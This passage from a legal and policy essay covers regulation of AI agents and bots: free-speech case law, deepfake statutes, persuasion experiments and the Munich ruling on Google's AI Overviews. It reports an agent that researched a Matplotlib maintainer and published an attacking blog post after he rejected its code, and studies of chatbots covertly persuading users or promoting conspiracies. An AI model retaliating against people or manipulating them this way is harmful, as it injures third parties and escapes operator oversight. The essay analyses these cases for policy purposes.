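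It would be hard to write an exemption that allowed Munger's study but not the Zurich team's, because both deceived people who had not agreed to take part. A law could more easily distinguish between collecting information and trying to influence people. Reporters and researchers who only observe how a site treats its visitors would need no label, as long as their requests did not slow the site down. Those who want to change people's behavior could seek an ethics board's approval first and tell the subjects afterward. This would prevent some valuable studies, and a board might approve some it should reject, but the public would at least learn what had happened.

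### What platforms may do and states may not

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Meta may ban false identities, X may suspend accounts that no person is operating, and Wikipedia's editors may forbid AI-written articles without meeting any level of First Amendment scrutiny. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited what platforms could remove, the Supreme Court sent both cases back for more analysis. But it explained that a platform is itself engaging in expression when it chooses and arranges posts for its main feed, and that a state may not interfere to produce a balance of opinion it prefers. According to Masnick, the judge in the Florida case again reasoned in June 2026 that the First Amendment protects content moderation, but let the case go to trial.

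*Moody* gives platforms a strong defense if a state tries to make them carry bots. They could also use it to challenge the AI AGENT Act, which would require covered platforms to admit authorized agents. That challenge would be stronger for a social feed than for a store like Amazon, where customers mostly see products. The protection may also shrink if platforms hand moderation over to AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in her concurrence whether a company that lets a model decide what to remove is still making its own expressive choice.

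The same freedom leaves users with little protection. A protest group that loses its page by mistake has no First Amendment claim against Meta. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not threaten a company to make it remove their critics. But it can be hard to prove that a platform acted under pressure, especially when its own rules were vague enough to justify the removal.

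States that regulate content directly have mostly lost in court. Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice, and in 2024 California responded to such videos with two laws. One, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it, from 120 days before an election until 60 days after. Satirists could avoid liability by labeling their work. California defended the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, according to an early order in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

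In his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025, Judge John Mendez held that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, and applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that California had less restrictive ways to protect them, and that the law both censored and compelled speech (Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label such content. Kohls and X argued that it forced platforms to censor users and conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post (Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230.

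Laws in other states have fared little better in court. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on deceptive election media after a challenge by the satirical site the Babylon Bee, according to The Washington Times (2026). Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes was still in force in February 2026, but only because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

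Montana's law is the most relevant to bot rules because it relied on disclosure. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, had mailed altered pictures of three candidates holding pride flags. The law's sponsor said it did not prohibit such pictures and only required a notice (KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*). Bartel's lawyers called the notice a government-drafted disclaimer (HLLI's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*). A judge blocked the law in September 2026, and Manney's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026) attributes the decision to concern about viewpoint discrimination, since the law singled out criticism. Calling a rule a disclosure rule therefore won't protect it in court if the duty to disclose depends on what the message says about a candidate.

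### The European and international test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both protect the freedom to receive and impart information, but allow restrictions that pass a four-part test.

1. Legality: the restriction has a basis in law clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids.
2. Legitimate aim: it serves a purpose that the treaty lists, such as protecting the rights of others or public order.
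3. Necessity: it answers a pressing social need, and a milder measure would not do.
4. Proportionality: the harm to expression is not excessive compared with the benefit.

Courts applying this test need not first classify a law as content-based or content-neutral. A disclosure rule limited to elections is therefore not suspect merely because it mentions elections. However, the European Court of Human Rights protects political debate strongly and gives states more latitude to regulate advertising.

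The basic disclosure duty in Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act should easily survive a free-expression challenge because it is clear, prevents deception and does not restrict the message. The Commission's further expectation that an agent disclose whom it represents is more vulnerable. A company fined only for withholding its client's name could object that nonbinding guidelines did not make the penalty foreseeable. The duty would also expose people with reasons to hide. Naming the client poses little risk when an agent buys a bicycle, but it may endanger a group of exiled dissidents when an agent answers questions on their behalf.

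European judges expect governments to weigh anonymity against other interests, though they do not treat it as absolute. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), Austrian courts had ordered a newspaper publisher to identify people who posted hostile comments about politicians. The European Court found a violation because the Austrian judges had not balanced the commenters' anonymity against the politicians' interests. Duties to remove posts quickly raise similar concerns. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned that they were "likely to undermine freedom of expression even in democratic societies" (quoted in Williams).

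Volume limits may be easier to defend in Europe than in the United States. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, partly because rich groups could otherwise distort public debate. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Buckley*. But the European vote was 9–8, and Animal Defenders could still campaign in newspapers and online. A limit covering every large platform would leave a speaker fewer alternatives.

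### A law that would survive most objections

A legislature that wants a law to withstand these challenges could begin with commerce, by requiring any agent that buys, sells or negotiates with a stranger to briefly identify itself as an agent. The agent would not have to name its owner unless the two sides reached a deal. The buyer in the Muse case would have received a notice under such a rule. *Zauderer* supports the rule in the United States, and it should easily pass the European test.

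In politics, the ban on secretly running more than ten accounts is more likely to withstand free-expression objections than a required label on every political bot. The threshold would exempt a teacher with a pen name, a satirist with one parody bot and a victim of abuse who keeps a second account. The operator of the 1,000 fake residents could comply without giving a name by disclosing on each account that one operator ran them all. The law should punish hiding common control, whether or not the posts are true. A state would need good evidence that secretly run networks mislead people about public opinion.

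Enforcement should fall on the operator. Platforms should have no deadline for removing suspected bots, and the state should need a judge's permission before it unmasks anyone. People who use a credential to prove they are human should not have to give their names. Anyone who knowingly makes a false report to silence a critic should pay a penalty. Journalists and researchers who only collect information should be exempt if they don't overload a site.

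Limits on how often people may post are legally safest when set by platforms, or by public bodies for their own comment pages. Nobody has tested this combination in court. The rule on multiple accounts carries the most risk, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether preventing covert manipulation is a good enough reason to restrict speech.

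## Harms that conduct rules do not reach

An agent can follow all the usual conduct rules if it labels itself as an AI, runs one account and posts no more often than a person would. It can still change someone's vote, accuse a company of fraud or try to shame a stranger. Changing a vote by argument is usually legitimate, but a false accusation can ruin a business.

### How well chatbots persuade

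Chatbots now change political opinions more than skilled people do in paid text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. Compared with a nonpolitical chat, the AI moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points. Champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and could earn bonuses, moved it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7.

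The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. A cap on the length and speed of replies might therefore remove this advantage, but it would still leave an agent that argues as well as a coached champion. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Participants knew the same things about their partner in both AI conditions, so the study cannot show whether disclosure would have mattered.

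Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that chatbots had also moved voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, several times as much as a typical political advertisement does. Tadepalli (2026) cites that result in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* but finds no evidence of similar effects outside experiments.

One reason may be that people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot unless they are paid to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters a custom-built chatbot, telling them it was AI and that the study might expose them to persuasion. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.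 Eight weeks later, that group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a hypothetical ballot proposal. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The secret instruction had little effect partly because 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. Even this restrained chatbot was at a commercial disadvantage, because its users were somewhat less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A basic AI label would not have exposed the instruction, because it would only have told users that the chatbot was AI, which they already knew. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect such instructions by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers, which means examining content.

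The open conversation is harder to object to. Participants rated that chatbot much more likely to be trying to persuade them, but it still persuaded them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, a labeled agent that argues accurately against Measure 4 does nothing wrong, no matter how many votes it changes.

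Accuracy matters more, because people seem to be poor at judging it in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,996 Americans who each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. They probably knew it was AI. The models could substantially raise or lower participants' belief in the theory, depending on the models' instructions. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. A content rule applied by the developer therefore helped where an AI label probably would not have.

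### Whether a label weakens the message

Political campaigns have begun to use AI to text voters, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Under a disclosure mandate, those voters would know the texts came from an AI, but they might respond to the argument the same way.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Almost everyone in the AI group believed the label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label and no label groups differed by 0.11 points. Given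 the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the effect by up to about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total.

The experiment took place in July 2024 and used fact-based messages on subjects that few people felt strongly about. The label "expert AI model" is also more flattering than "automated account", the sort of label a law might require. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but in another, the label made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. Some of the disagreement may arise because asking people how persuasive a message seems is different from measuring whether they changed their minds.

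These findings may be compatible with the sales experiment in which disclosure cut purchases from a voice chatbot by almost 80 percent. A person can hang up on a sales call, whereas survey participants have already agreed to read the message. A label may therefore drive away much of an operator's audience without making the argument less convincing to those who stay.

### Google's liability for AI Overviews

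AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its search results and labels as AI. In January 2026, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for "Verlagshaus24", a name linked to two related German publishers. The overview for the suggested search began with "Yes" and accused the business of trapping customers in subscriptions and changing its name to avoid recognition.

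In May a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google's system had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and because it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have no adequate remedy, since they could not sue other websites for claims those sites had never published.

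Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a false statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. German courts apply the same principle to newspaper front pages, since many people read no further. The judges added that the AI overview itself contained no warning that it might be unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if users had to check every link. An AI label shows readers that an AI wrote an accusation, but the accused business can still lose customers who believe it.

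The publishers relied on a German right that protects companies' reputations, much as defamation law does. An order to stop does not require proof of fault, so it did not matter that nobody at Google had meant to accuse them. A claim for damages would be harder to win. The publishers also lost on two points. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, they had not disproved a statement that they worked with a debt collector, and another statement they complained about did not appear in either overview.

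The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal. Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on liability, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm (*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. It reasoned that users understand such summaries to come from other websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). Germany's highest civil court may settle part of the question in an appeal from the Hamm case.

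### An agent's attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from the account crabby-rathbun. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets agents act online with little supervision. Willison (2026) reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent researched his background before writing the post. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code only because an AI had submitted it.

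The account did little to hide that it was an AI agent. Mossdorf notes in *WTF* that its profile described it as a crustacean, and Shambaugh referred to its website when he rejected the code. But nobody knew who was behind it, and Shambaugh called it "an AI agent of unknown ownership" in a summary in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that people often exaggerate what such agents do on their own, so a person may have had a larger part in the post than it appeared.

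A disclosure rule would have added little here, and rules on coordination or scale would not have applied to one account with one post. Defamation law also offers limited help, because much of the post was opinion about Shambaugh's motives, and its central factual claim, that he had turned down the code because it came from an AI, seems to have been roughly true. If the post contained damaging falsehoods, he could sue over those, but he would first have to find someone to sue.

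Being able to trace the agent's operator would probably have helped most. Shambaugh could have asked the operator to remove the post and stop the agent, without going to court. The operator might also have supervised the agent more carefully if its conduct could be traced to them. By contrast, when Ars Technica's article on the affair turned out to contain quotations fabricated by AI, readers knew which publisher was responsible, and Ars Technica withdrew the article.

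| Case | AI label | Traceable operator | Law on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled agent that argues accurately | Present, with little effect on persuasion | Would show whose interests it serves | Does not apply |
| Google's AI Overview | Present, but no help to the publishers | Already known | Stopped most of the claims, subject to appeal |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Hardly needed | Probably the best remedy | Covers only damaging falsehoods |

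### Holding operators to ordinary law

Defamation, fraud, threats and the publication of sexual images without consent are already illegal in many places, whatever tool the offender uses. The argument for applying these laws to operators is that people should not escape responsibility by delegating the act to software. The security expert Bruce Schneier takes this view of companies, writing that one that "won't stand by the statements its agents make" does not deserve customers (quoted in Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*).

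Sexual deepfakes of real people are the clearest example. One image from one labeled account can do lasting harm, and a notice that AI made it does not restore the victim's privacy. The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such deepfakes without consent. Platforms already combine conduct rules with content rules. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied 40 popular platforms and found that just over two-thirds had explicit policies on AI-generated content. Most of these platforms applied their existing content rules to AI-generated material and also provided for disclosure.

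Laws written for people often depend on what the offender knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an agent chose the words. Suppose a seller tells an agent to get the best price for a bicycle, and the agent invents a service history. The buyer has been deceived, but the seller did not lie and may not have known that the agent did. A fraud charge against the seller would probably fail, although the buyer might still be able to cancel the sale. The same problem arises in American defamation cases brought by public figures, who must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

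Making operators responsible once they have been notified of a harm solves part of this problem. The Munich court considered whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained to Google by email and through its online form. An operator who leaves a false blog post online after a credible complaint can no longer claim not to have known. A complaint comes too late to help the bicycle buyer, so operators should also have to take reasonable care when they let an agent make promises or handle money. Responsibility should fall first on the operator, who sets the agent's goal and can stop it. Developers that run their own products, as Google does, should be responsible for those products.

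### The risk to lawful speech

The main objection is that companies will suppress far more than the law forbids. Suppose an AI search service earns one cent for each critical answer about a business, and one such answer in 100,000 leads to a claim that costs it $20,000. The expected cost is 20 cents per answer, so the service would do better to refuse them all, including accurate warnings about real scams. Users would bear most of the loss. Grünecker, a law firm, warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Moody adds that Google could drop AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company might have to leave the country because generated answers are its whole service.

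Schneier accepts that some uses of agents may become unprofitable. That seems right for an AI lawyer that invents precedents, but a search service that never criticizes a business would help dishonest businesses. The Munich case suggests a milder remedy. In later overviews for the same search, Google told users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts, which corrected the error and kept the warning about the other company.

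Requiring operators to correct specific statements after a complaint would suppress less speech than holding them liable for every mistake. Dishonest businesses could still use complaints to remove true criticism, much as trolls could misuse a system for reporting bots. Complainants should therefore have to identify the statement and give evidence that it is false, and operators should be able to keep it up and defend it in court. Legislators should also prefer general laws to AI-specific ones, since courts have struck down several laws aimed at election deepfakes.

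### How the two kinds of rule fit together

Conduct rules that identify operators make content law easier to enforce, because a victim cannot sue an unidentified operator. Content law covers the single false accusation, which rules on coordination and scale miss. The Regulatory Review argues that Congress should treat coordinated deception as a structural problem, not just a matter of moderating posts. That approach makes sense for bot farms, but Shambaugh was harmed by a single post. The editorial exemption in Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act combines both approaches, since readers get either an AI label or someone to hold responsible for the text.

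Content-based and behavior-based rules conflict over anonymity. Someone suing for defamation needs the operator's name, but a good disclosure rule lets a political critic admit to using an agent without giving their name. Requiring every operator to register publicly would help people like Shambaugh but expose dissidents. It would be better for a platform or credential issuer to hold the name and release it only when a judge finds that the victim has a serious claim.

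Labels can also weaken content law if operators use them as an excuse. If courts accepted Google's argument that users know AI makes mistakes, every labeled agent would have some freedom to defame. Disclosure laws should state that a label does not reduce liability for what the agent says.

Even together, the rules miss some false claims. Suppose one labeled agent falsely tells voters that Measure 4 will close the county hospital. It breaks no conduct rule, and the claim does not defame, threaten or defraud anyone. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) similarly reports that openly artificial chatbots got voting facts wrong before the 2026 US midterms. Polling hours have an official answer, so a law could require companies to correct errors about them without judging a political dispute. Whether a ballot measure would close a hospital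 is often a contested prediction. Platforms and developers can set their own accuracy rules for such claims, but a government that did so would be deciding what is true, which conduct rules are meant to avoid.
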